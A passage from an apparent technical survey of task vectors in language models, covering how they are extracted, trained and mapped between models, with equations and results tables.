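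The rank argument would also rule out a task on which the vector succeeded. If the model applied a rank-one matrix to letters, it could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, yet the vector for that task scored 0.91. The later layers must therefore supply most of the mapping. On the trigger account, a vector from mixed prompts would blend two triggers, and nothing would determine which one applies. This account also explains the exceptions, since "opposite" is one familiar relation that works in both directions. The failure on two-way tasks seems real, but the experiment doesn't show that low rank causes it.

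The evidence better supports the idea that the vector is a weighted sum. In pretrained models, just before the layer where injection works best, the final arrow draws on the outputs of all the demonstrations. When Dong and colleagues altered the demonstrations one at a time, altering later ones changed the vector more, as their theory predicts for models in which tokens cannot attend to later tokens.

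But the vector is not equivalent to an ordinary demonstration. On tasks such as forming plurals, Llama-13B scored 85% with a vector made from ten demonstrations and 56% with one real demonstration in its prompt. In the version of their paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Dong and colleagues accordingly call task vectors "representative demonstrations".

If one vector acts like one demonstration, several different vectors should help more than one. Dong and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden state at every arrow of a short prompt. On the two-way tasks, with four demonstrations also in the prompt, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. The extra vectors improved accuracy, as predicted, but by only 2.1 points, and more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

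### Rules spread over several demonstrations

Rules that no single example can define pose a different challenge. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-7B on such a rule in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*. They labelled random strings 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. The pair "wkc → 0" fits many rules, and only more examples can show where the boundary lies. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80% accuracy, whereas a single demonstration raised its accuracy at naming capitals from zero to 70%.

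A vector from the last token worked well for capitals but left accuracy on string length near the 50% expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues then looked for the missing information at the demonstrations' answers:

1. They ran the model on normal demonstrations and saved the hidden state at each answer token.
2. They wrote a second prompt with different strings and random labels, which gives no information about the rule.
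3. They put the saved states at the answer tokens of the second prompt.

In the middle layers, this brought accuracy on the main length task close to its usual level. The table compares the two kinds of vector on a wider set of rules. The single vectors are averages over many prompts.

| Rule for answering 1 | Demonstrations | Single task vector | States at all answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five characters (only a and b) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
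| More than five characters (all letters) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digit of at least 5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 8 examples | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same, 16 examples | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The answer tokens outperformed the single vector on every rule except the one for digits, where the single vector did slightly better. On the three tasks the model did best with demonstrations, the answer tokens preserved 52–59% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 27–39% for the single vector. So the rule information is spread out, and although the single vector holds some of it, the answer tokens don't hold all of it.

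Zheng and colleagues call the saved states "rule vectors" because the states do not depend on a record of exact string lengths. Removing the directions that encode length from the middle layers hardly changed accuracy. But each state could still hold something simpler than a rule, such as "a short string with the label 0". The model could then compare the new string with these records, much as Gao and Gao's circuit looks up labels. In that case the model never compresses the examples into a rule, so a better extraction method would not find one.

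In the capitals task, patching the answer tokens also helps, but mainly in earlier layers, and the information then converges on the last token. This matches the two-stage process that Bakalova and colleagues traced in Gemma.

### Vectors that cover only the next step

A task can also be spread over the answer. Li and colleagues, who had found usable vectors in Gemma 3 only immediately before an answer, also tested tasks with several outputs. Some of these tasks repeated one operation, such as giving the antonyms of three words, while others required a different operation for each word.

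When the operations differed, the vector from the colon before the answer carried only the first one. With some repeated tasks and some operations on whole lists, that vector's effect lasted through the full answer. The vectors for later operations appeared at the commas between the outputs, just before the model needed them. Injecting the states from the commas alone did not fully restore those operations, so the information for the whole task seems to be divided between the colon and the commas.

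The model can therefore represent a task as a series of smaller ones, even when a reader sees only one task in the prompt. This is a problem for the claim that a single vector encodes "the task", although the vector at the colon may contain more information than these tests reveal. The vector for a lone antonym differs slightly from the vector for an antonym that begins a series, and this difference may include information about later steps that injection at one token can't activate.

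Counting was difficult even with a one-word answer. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors improved with more examples in the prompt. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. On these two, the vector's accuracy with 32 examples was less than half of the model's accuracy from demonstrations, in all three Gemma models. Li and colleagues found the same difficulty in Qwen3 models and with function vectors, so it doesn't depend on overwriting the hidden state. They suggest that counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, which a vector at one token and layer may not be able to trigger.

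In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto found a similar contrast between two tasks about the same sentences. One task is to find the negation cue, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other is to find the cue's scope, which in this example is "call customer service often". The researchers tested function vectors and copied hidden states in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, using only sentences the model had handled correctly with ten demonstrations.

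The best vectors scored about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen on the cue, but between 0% and 50% on the scope, depending on the model and the form of the answer. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the scope scores may be lower because the vector doesn't convey that the answer has several words, or because the models handle scope poorly.

Long answers can't be the whole problem, because the vectors still had little effect in GPT-J when the model only had to give the last word of the scope. The second explanation has more support, since with demonstrations the models found that last word only 25–33% of the time, while a heuristic baseline scored 57%. However, with demonstrations Qwen copied out the whole scope correctly 76% of the time, and even among the sentences it got right, the vectors restored at most half of the answers.

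### The drop on ordinary classification

Vectors also recover surprisingly little on standard classification benchmarks, which are more ordinary than the tasks in the failures so far. Kwon and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight datasets, with labels such as the topic of a news article, the sentiment of a film review or the type of a question. Each prompt with demonstrations had 30 of them. The averages were as follows:

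| Method | Average accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.48% | – |
| Function vector | 66.75% | 17% |
| Hendel and colleagues' vector | 70.75% | 38% |
| Linear Task Vector | 75.46% | 62% |
| Demonstrations | 82.66% | – |

In Llama-2-13B, the three vectors recovered 4%, 43% and 85%, so the order was the same but the sizes of the gaps were not.

The scoring method probably explains much of the contrast with earlier experiments. Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the allowed labels and take the highest, so a zero-shot prompt is not penalized when the model's most likely next word is not a label. A vector can therefore raise the score only by improving the choice between labels, whereas in the earlier experiments it could gain a great deal just by making the model answer in the right form. The small recovery fractions suggest that extracted vectors improve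 this choice much less than their scores elsewhere imply.

The results for individual datasets fit that explanation. On DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into categories, zero-shot accuracy was 69.0%, and the function vector raised it to only 69.4%. Hendel and colleagues' vector reached 83.2%, and demonstrations reached 97.7%.

### A vector that changes with the query

Kwon and colleagues argue that a task vector should reproduce the effect of the demonstrations, and that accuracy is an indirect measure of this. They compare the model's label probabilities with demonstrations, $P_{\text{icl}}$, with its probabilities under the vector, $P_{\text{tv}}$:

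$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when an answer that is likely with demonstrations becomes unlikely with the vector. The measure does not require correct labels, and it penalises a vector whether it does better or worse than the demonstrations. In tests on four datasets and two models, lower divergence went with higher accuracy, and most correlations had a magnitude above 0.6.

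The Linear Task Vector aims to reduce this divergence. Let $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ be the final layer's hidden state for a query without demonstrations, and $h_{\text{icl}}(x)$ the state for the same query with them. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model both ways on 256 queries without labels.
2. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two states from the zero-shot state:

$$W = \arg\min_W \sum_{j=1}^{256} \big\lVert h_{\text{icl}}(x_j) - h_{\text{zs}}(x_j) - W h_{\text{zs}}(x_j) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

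3. For a new query, compute $v = W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ and add it to the final hidden state.

The second step is ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients.

The method with the best score no longer represents the task as one fixed vector, because $v$ changes with every query and only $W$ stays fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million entries, whereas an ordinary task vector has 4,096. Since only 256 queries determine $W$, its rank is at most 256, and one could store it as about 2.1 million numbers, which is still 512 times the size of a task vector.

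The choice of layer matters too. Nothing follows the final layer except the model's output stage, which scores a label $c$ by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that label's column $u_c$. With the added vector, the score is

$$u_c \cdot (h_{\text{zs}} + W h_{\text{zs}}) = \theta_c \cdot h_{\text{zs}}, \qquad \theta_c = (I + W)^\top u_c$$

For classification, the Linear Task Vector is therefore a linear classifier on the zero-shot state, trained to match the model's own behaviour with demonstrations. It resembles the $\theta \cdot x$ that Hendel and colleagues used to explain their idea, but here $\theta$ comes from a regression over many queries, and the model need not form anything like it when it reads a prompt. The result mainly shows that the zero-shot state already contains much of the information needed to tell the classes apart.

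Part of the method's advantage comes from the number of queries it learns from. Its average accuracy was 72.2% with 64 queries and 75.2% with 256. The method also had the lowest divergence on all eight datasets, but this is weak independent evidence because the regression reduces an upper bound on that divergence.

The Linear Task Vector had only a small advantage over a function vector on linear regression, a task that the model must learn from the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared error was 5.13 with the Linear Task Vector, 5.23 with a function vector and 3.97 with demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues also transferred the method from a 72-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one, which raises separate questions about where the gain comes from.

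### Repeating what the attention heads do

In October 2026, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, started from an exact description of how demonstrations change one attention head. Some of the head's attention goes to the demonstrations $\mathcal{C}$ and the rest to the query's own tokens. Let $u'$ be the output the head would give if it could attend only to the query's tokens. Its actual output is

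$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad b = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \alpha_i v_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention to token $i$, $v_i$ is that token's value, and $w$ is the share of attention left for the query. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, then $w = 0.3$. The head keeps three-tenths of the output it would have given without them, and $b$ is what it retrieves from them.

The equation is exact for every input, but $w$ and $b$ depend on the query. A task operator approximates them with their averages over 32 prompts. Xiong and colleagues store these averages for every head and for several kinds of token position: each fixed token of the prompt template, the words of the query and the tokens the model generates. In a run without demonstrations, they multiply each head's output by the averaged $w$ and add the averaged $b$.

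The difference is largest on tasks where the answer depends on the whole input, such as reversing a sequence or removing its duplicates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Hendel and colleagues' vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reverse | 6 | 6 | 52 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, remove duplicates | 2 | 2 | 28 | 38 |
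| Qwen3-8B, reverse | 9 | 21 | 60 | 67 |
| Qwen3-8B, remove duplicates | 9 | 57 | 66 | 77 |

Zero-shot accuracy was zero in all four cases. The function vector reached 57% on removing duplicates in Qwen, recovering about three-quarters of the gap, so fixed vectors do not fail on all such tasks.

Removing the operator from some positions shows which positions each task depends on. For translation in Qwen3-4B, accuracy stayed at 67% with the operator applied only at the template tokens. For reversal, accuracy fell from 39% with the full operator to 9% without the positions of the query's words, and to 18% without those of the generated tokens. A vector at a single token therefore leaves out most of what the demonstrations change in reversal.

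Xiong and colleagues also argue that the scaling is essential. On the translation, grammar and sequence tasks, an operator with only $b$ at the template tokens scored zero. That test seems too harsh, because Hendel and colleagues' vector also has no scaling, yet it scored 44% on translation in the same model. On school mathematics, the version without scaling cut accuracy from 75% zero-shot to 35%, so adding $b$ everywhere was probably disrupting the model.

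*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, from November, goes further in the same direction. In it, Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, fit a matrix and a fixed vector at every layer to predict how demonstrations change the attention output. They call this attention patching. The correction to the output is

$$\widehat{\delta O} = Z\,\Delta W + \Delta b$$

where $Z$ holds the heads' outputs without demonstrations. As with the Linear Task Vector, ridge regression finds the coefficients. The researchers then add $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ to the model's own weights and biases, so the method takes no extra time per query.

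On 12 classification benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 73.5% zero-shot and 78.6% with demonstrations. Attention patching scored 80.7%, and the Linear Task Vector scored 76.6%. Attention patching scored 80.6% with only the matrices, but 72.8% with only the fixed vectors, slightly worse than no intervention.

This is good evidence that a correction applied to every token should depend on the input. It is weaker evidence against a task vector added at one well-chosen position, because the fixed-vector version added the same vector at every position in a layer.

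About three-quarters of the patch's average advantage over demonstrations comes from one dataset, MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Demonstrations lowered accuracy there from 66.9% to 50.7%, while the patch scored 68.7%. The patch's higher average therefore doesn't mean that it captured the effect of demonstrations more fully. By Kwon and colleagues' divergence measure, avoiding the drop on MRPC would count as a failure to reproduce in-context learning.

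Correcting only the final layer at the end of the prompt, as the Linear Task Vector does, works poorly for longer answers. On school mathematics problems, with about 1,000 tokens of demonstrations, Woo and colleagues report 39.9% with the Linear Task Vector, compared with 51.4% zero-shot, 69.6% with demonstrations and 70.4% with attention patching. A change to the attention layers can keep affecting the output as the model writes, which a reasoning task needs.

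Attention patching also has features of both kinds of task vector. It starts from changes in activations but produces a change in weights, like a weight-space task vector made without fine-tuning.

### Two fixed vectors, trained on answers

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026), also from October 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method, STAVE, stores just two vectors per task and adds them to the token embeddings before the first layer. It adds a readout vector to the last token of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer, and a context vector to the other parts of the query and its instructions. Gradient descent trains both vectors on correct answers, using prompts with and without demonstrations, while the model's weights stay frozen.

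STAVE averaged 91.5% on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks across five language models. The same models averaged 12.5% zero-shot, 90.8% with 15 demonstrations, and 75.8% with Hendel and colleagues' extracted vector. Fixed vectors are therefore enough for these tasks, even though extracted vectors score well below 15 demonstrations.

A fixed vector added at the input can change the final hidden state differently for each query, because every layer processes the vector together with the query's words. The Linear Task Vector and attention patching get this flexibility from matrices instead. When Ding and colleagues injected the vectors at later layers, the gains generally shrank.

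They also explain why two vectors work better than one shared by all tokens. Before training, they measured the direction in which each group of embeddings should move to improve the answer. For the readout and context tokens, these directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.20. A single shared vector moves both groups in the same direction, and it scored about 28 to 44 points lower, depending on how strongly the directions conflicted.

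Without the vectors, a vision-language model often ranked the correct answer first among the task's possible answers but almost never produced it. The readout vector alone made the model answer, while the context vector mainly improved the ranking. Ding and colleagues conclude that the two vectors "mainly elicit answers the model already holds", which is close to the trigger account. Like other trained vectors, these need not resemble anything that demonstrations create.

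### Capacity or construction?

Other trained vectors also suggest that a vector's size is rarely what limits it on familiar tasks. Yang and colleagues trained vectors that could outperform demonstrations, and *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes a single vector trained by gradient descent on several tasks at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one vector carried up to nine tasks without a measurable loss of accuracy. A hidden state therefore has room for several tasks, but the model may not gather them in one place while it reads demonstrations. This could explain why Li and colleagues found that a vector from a mixed prompt carries only the first operation.

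Specifying one unfamiliar rule is also different from carrying nine familiar tasks, because the vector would have to record where an arbitrary boundary lies or what each of many new labels means. The trained vector may just hold nine triggers, one for each familiar task, much as composed vectors combine two.

The low-rank limit is unresolved for the same reason. Dong and colleagues tested extracted vectors, so their results can't show whether a single vector is unable to specify a two-way task or whether averaging degraded the vectors they tested. A direct test would train a vector on mixed-case letters and try it on letters left out of training. If the vector worked, the limit would come from extracting vectors from demonstrations. If it failed at every layer while a trained matrix succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence that the task needs more than one vector.

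## Mapping a vector from one model into another

To move a vector between separately trained models, researchers must fit an alignment map between their hidden states. This makes a successful transfer harder to interpret, because the vector may work thanks to information the map acquired during fitting.

### Why copying fails

Models differ in depth as well as in the size of their hidden states. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 20 is three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but less than halfway through the larger one.

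Two models of the same size and depth can still use different coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that one can multiply the hidden states at some layer by any invertible matrix $M$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the layers that follow. The model's outputs stay the same, but every vector taken from that layer changes.

In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) observed such a mismatch of coordinates in two vision models with the same architecture and width but different training images. The models were largely alike in which inputs they represented as similar, but their hidden states for the same input had a cosine similarity close to zero. Rotating one set of states to match the other raised this similarity substantially.

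Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) copied steering vectors directly between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. One vector was for corrigibility, the willingness to let people change the model's goals. Llama 3.1's own vector raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 82% to 90%, but the vector copied from Llama 2 lowered it to 48%.

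Most of the copied vectors moved the probabilities towards 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. This can look like success when the starting probability is low. On questions about coordinating with other AI systems, the copied vector raised Llama 3.1's score from 20% to 50%, and vectors passed through a random matrix did the same.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

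A simple map can only work if two models organise information in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

Murphy and Brostow provide some of the best recent support. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They then compared the patterns of similarity among these directions across 23 language models from five families, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (matching patterns). Pairs of models from different families averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled.

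They also fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. The rotated vectors kept 92% of the steering effect achieved with an unrestricted linear map. In one demonstration, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model and rotated it into a vision-language model. When they added the rotated vector while the second model processed a photo of a dog, the model answered "elephant".

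These results support the idea that models converge in how they organise their vocabulary. They give less support to the idea that models keep converging as they grow, because agreement increased with size only up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off.

Other studies have found clear exceptions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that models store for individual tokens. The arrangement of these vectors was mostly similar across model sizes within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but much less similar within the Gemma 2 family.

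In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran the early layers of one model, mapped the hidden states into another model, and finished the computation there. With GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07. With Gemma-2-2B feeding into Gemma-2-9B, it was 3.28, much worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). They accept a weak form of the hypothesis that good models share features, but think it unlikely that such models share every feature.

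Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) restrict their *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* to models with the same tokeniser and similar training data. They note that Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with the kind of linear map that Bello and colleagues favour.

Even strong convergence would not guarantee that task vectors transfer. Language models train on much of the same text, so they could represent common words similarly but still represent a task from the prompt differently. The task information that Tang and colleagues isolated occupied only about 70 of 4,096 dimensions, so two models could match closely overall and still differ in those 70.

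### Fitting the map

Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the hidden states of models A and B on the same text $x$. Most methods look for a matrix $M$, and sometimes an offset $b$, that minimise

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert^2$$

With no offset and no penalty, this is ordinary least squares. The offset makes the map affine, and a positive $\alpha$ turns the method into ridge regression.

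A map from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-2-9B has about 14.7 million entries, so it can easily overfit. If the sampled hidden states do not cover every direction, infinitely many maps fit them equally well. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, warn that some of these maps greatly amplify directions that the data contain little information about.

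Orthogonal Procrustes avoids this by allowing only rotations and reflections. After centring the hidden states, one computes a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations and a scaling, and discards the scaling:

$$\sum_x h_B(x)\, h_A(x)^\top = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

If the models have different widths, $R$ matches as many dimensions as the narrower model has. Because $R$ preserves lengths and angles within those dimensions, it cannot amplify noise, but it also cannot correct for a feature that takes up much more of the hidden state in one model than in the other.

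A low-rank map restricts $M$ in another way, by writing it as $M = PQ^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ each have only $r$ columns. For the two models above, $r = 64$ leaves about 490,000 numbers to fit. Such a map keeps at most 64 directions, so it works only if the task information lies in them. Even an unrestricted map has limited rank when the source model is narrower than the target. Chen and colleagues note that anything they transfer from a smaller model into a larger one can only occupy a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model's hidden state.

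Lee and colleagues fit their map without any text, using the unembedding vectors with which each model scores possible next tokens. They find the least-squares map from one model's vectors to the other's over 100,000 tokens. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the final hidden state makes that token more likely. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, adding the same vector at an earlier layer may have a similar effect. The logit lens relies on the same reasoning, which is weaker in the middle layers. Many effective task vectors do not decode to sensible words, so a map fitted on the vocabulary could easily distort them.

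### Matching texts and layers

Each pair of hidden states has to come from comparable points in the same text. This is easy if the models share a tokeniser, because one can match the states token by token. For models that divide text differently, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses only the last token of each text.

They also choose layers at the same relative depth, about 44% of the way through each model. Chen and colleagues pick a layer in the smaller model and pair it with the layer in the larger model whose hidden states correlate best with its own. This pairs layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. Bello and colleagues also aim for a similar relative depth, but match layer 20 of the same small model with layer 20 of the large one. Neither study tests the other's pairing.

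| Study | Map | Fitted on | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Affine, by ridge regression | 12,800 texts from Wikipedia articles | Same relative depth |
| Chen and colleagues | Affine, both directions trained together | 180,000 samples of web text | Highest correlation |
| Bello and colleagues | Affine | 10 million tokens of general text | Layer 20 in both models |
| Huang and colleagues | Least squares | Texts about the same concept or another one | Chosen by the experimenters |
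| Lee and colleagues | Least squares | 100,000 unembedding vectors | Chosen for each transfer |

### Why a map fitted on the task proves less

Huang and colleagues fitted some of their maps on the same contrasting texts that defined the steering vector. A short calculation shows that this almost guarantees success.

Suppose the vector for happiness in each model is the average difference between its hidden states for $n$ happy texts and $n$ sad ones:

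$$v_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(h_A(x_i^+) - h_A(x_i^-)\right)$$

and likewise for $v_B$. Let $e(x) = h_B(x) - M h_A(x)$ be the error that the map leaves on text $x$. Then

$$M v_A = v_B - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(e(x_i^+) - e(x_i^-)\right)$$

The transferred vector $M v_A$ equals the target model's own vector $v_B$ minus an average of fitting errors. If there are fewer texts than dimensions in the source model, least squares can generally reduce every error to zero, so that $M v_A = v_B$ exactly.

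This would be true even if model A had assigned each text a list of random numbers. The map would learn which random list goes with which hidden state in model B and reproduce model B's own steering vector without any information from model A. The same applies to a task vector averaged over prompts if the map is fitted on those prompts.

A map fitted on unrelated text avoids this problem because the fitting provides no information about the task. However, it fits text related to the task less well. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts they used for testing. If a transfer through such a map fails, the cause may therefore be the map rather than the models.

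### Two rules for moving a direction

Even with a good map, the right way to transfer a direction depends on its use. A steering vector is a change added to a hidden state. A probe is a set of weights that turns a hidden state into a score. Sadeghi and Becker use a different rule to transfer each, and Chen and colleagues had used the same two rules earlier.

If a displacement $\delta$ changes model A's hidden state from $h$ to $h + \delta$, the mapped state changes by

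$$\big(M(h + \delta) + b\big) - \big(Mh + b\big) = M\delta$$

so a displacement moves by the forward map, and the offset cancels. A probe $w$ in model A gives the score $w^\top h_A$. To get the same score in model B, one has to convert B's state back into A's coordinates with a reverse map $N$, fitted separately:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

The transpose of the reverse map therefore transfers the probe. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it does not affect the ranking.

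A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose the forward map doubles the first coordinate and halves the second:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

As a displacement, $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$. As a probe, it becomes $(0.5, 2)$. The cosine similarity between the two is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 2}{2^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{2}{4.25} \approx 0.47$$

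We can check the probe with the state $(3, 4)$, which scores 7 in model A. The corresponding state in model B is $(6, 2)$, and the transferred probe $(0.5, 2)$ also gives it 7. The vector $(2, 0.5)$ would give it 13.

For a rotation $R$, the reverse map is $R^\top$, and its transpose is $R$ again. The two rules then give the same vector.

The rules imply that a function vector should be mapped without the offset, because it is added to a hidden state. Hendel and colleagues' task vector is a complete hidden state that replaces another, so it needs the offset.

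### Probes transferred better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Within each model, they first compared several directions for truthfulness and for sentiment. These ranged from the plain difference between the average hidden states for positive and negative examples to directions that also adjust for variation within each class. The adjusted directions made the best probes, but steering worked best with the plain difference or directions closer to it.

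As a probe in Gemma, the plain difference for truthfulness ranked a true answer above a false one only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding it still made the model favour true answers, so good probe transfer is not evidence that a steering vector will transfer.

They then moved the best probe and the plain difference from each model to every other. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The table shows the truthfulness results as a fraction of what the target model's own direction achieved. For probes, this fraction uses the ranking score's margin above chance.

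| Transfer | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

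Using the wrong rule to map a vector matters most when Gemma is involved. Gemma's steering vectors had no useful effect on truthfulness in the other two models when mapped with the probe rule, but they had more than 60% of the effect of the target model's own vector when mapped with the displacement rule. A transfer can therefore fail because of an algebraic mistake in the mapping.

Across both concepts, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's performance, and transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect. The probe kept a larger share in 11 of 12 cases, but the difference is less clear than this count suggests. The target's own probes were nearly perfect, so a much weaker transferred probe could still keep most of their performance. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65–79% and did better in 9 of 12 cases. The 12 cases also involve only three models,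 and nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

A rotation fitted on the same neutral text moved probes about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker did not use the rotation for steering, but this would be worth testing. Murphy and Brostow's 92% result suggests that a rotation might be enough, while the large differences between the two rules suggest that the ridge maps here are far from rotations. Both findings can be true because Murphy and Brostow aligned directions defined by their effect on output words, not whole hidden states.

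A transferred vector can also have a similar effect to the target model's own vector without pointing in a similar direction, as with vectors from different prompt formats. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped the sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the results had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but still had about 70% of its effect.

### Moving tones and attitudes

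Huang and colleagues transferred steering vectors between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. GPT-4o mini rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly the models' answers expressed each of two emotions. The table shows the average ratings across the six possible transfers, for maps fitted on texts about the same emotion and maps fitted on texts about another concept.

| Emotion | No vector | Target's own vector | Transferred, map from the same emotion | Transferred, map from another concept |
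|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

When the map was fitted on the same emotion, the transferred vectors outperformed the target model's own, but the calculation above shows that this is weak evidence of a shared representation. When the map was fitted on another concept, the gain shrank by about 60% for happiness and almost 90% for fear. Most of the remaining gain for happiness came from transfers between Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, which worked nearly as well in both directions as they had with the same-emotion map.

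The other tests included six attitudes, such as sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. When the models chose between two prepared answers, maps fitted on another concept worked in the intended direction in 34 of 36 cases, though often by only a few points. When the models wrote their own answers, 13 of the 36 transfers scored below the model without any vector, compared with 3 for maps fitted on the same attitude. Maps fitted on an unrelated concept therefore transfer some of the effect, but much less reliably in free text than in multiple choice.

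Bello and colleagues tested transfer within one family, from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, using a map fitted on general text. They steered the larger model towards 13 attitudes and traits, such as narcissism and openness, once with its own vector and once with the mapped vector from the smaller model. For each question, they measured how strongly the larger model preferred one of two answers. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the attitude or trait.

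These correlations are a poor measure of transfer. The model prefers one answer to some questions even without steering, and that alone would make the two sets of preferences similar. If neither vector had any effect, the correlation would be perfect. Bello and colleagues should instead compare how much each vector changed the preferences. They also add the map's offset to the steering vector, although it should cancel. Adding it gives all 13 transferred vectors a common component unrelated to the trait.

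The demonstrations with single features are easier to interpret. Without steering, the larger model continued one prompt by mentioning getting a new religion. When steered with a dog feature mapped from the smaller model, it mentioned a dog-catcher instead. This shows that a topic can transfer, at least between two models from the same family.

Lee and colleagues used their map, derived from unembedding vectors, to move vectors for attitudes from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. In most cases, the probability of the target answer changed with the vector's strength much as it did with the larger model's own vector. Vectors moved between GPT-2 models of different sizes also reduced toxic language, usually about as well as the receiving model's own vectors.

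Some of the transferred vectors decoded to apt words. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's vector for short-sighted choices gave "immediate" and "simpler" in the 3-billion-parameter model. It is informative that the method works at all, because the map contains nothing about attitudes or any particular text. But the method favours vectors that act by promoting certain words.

### Some languages transferred and others did not

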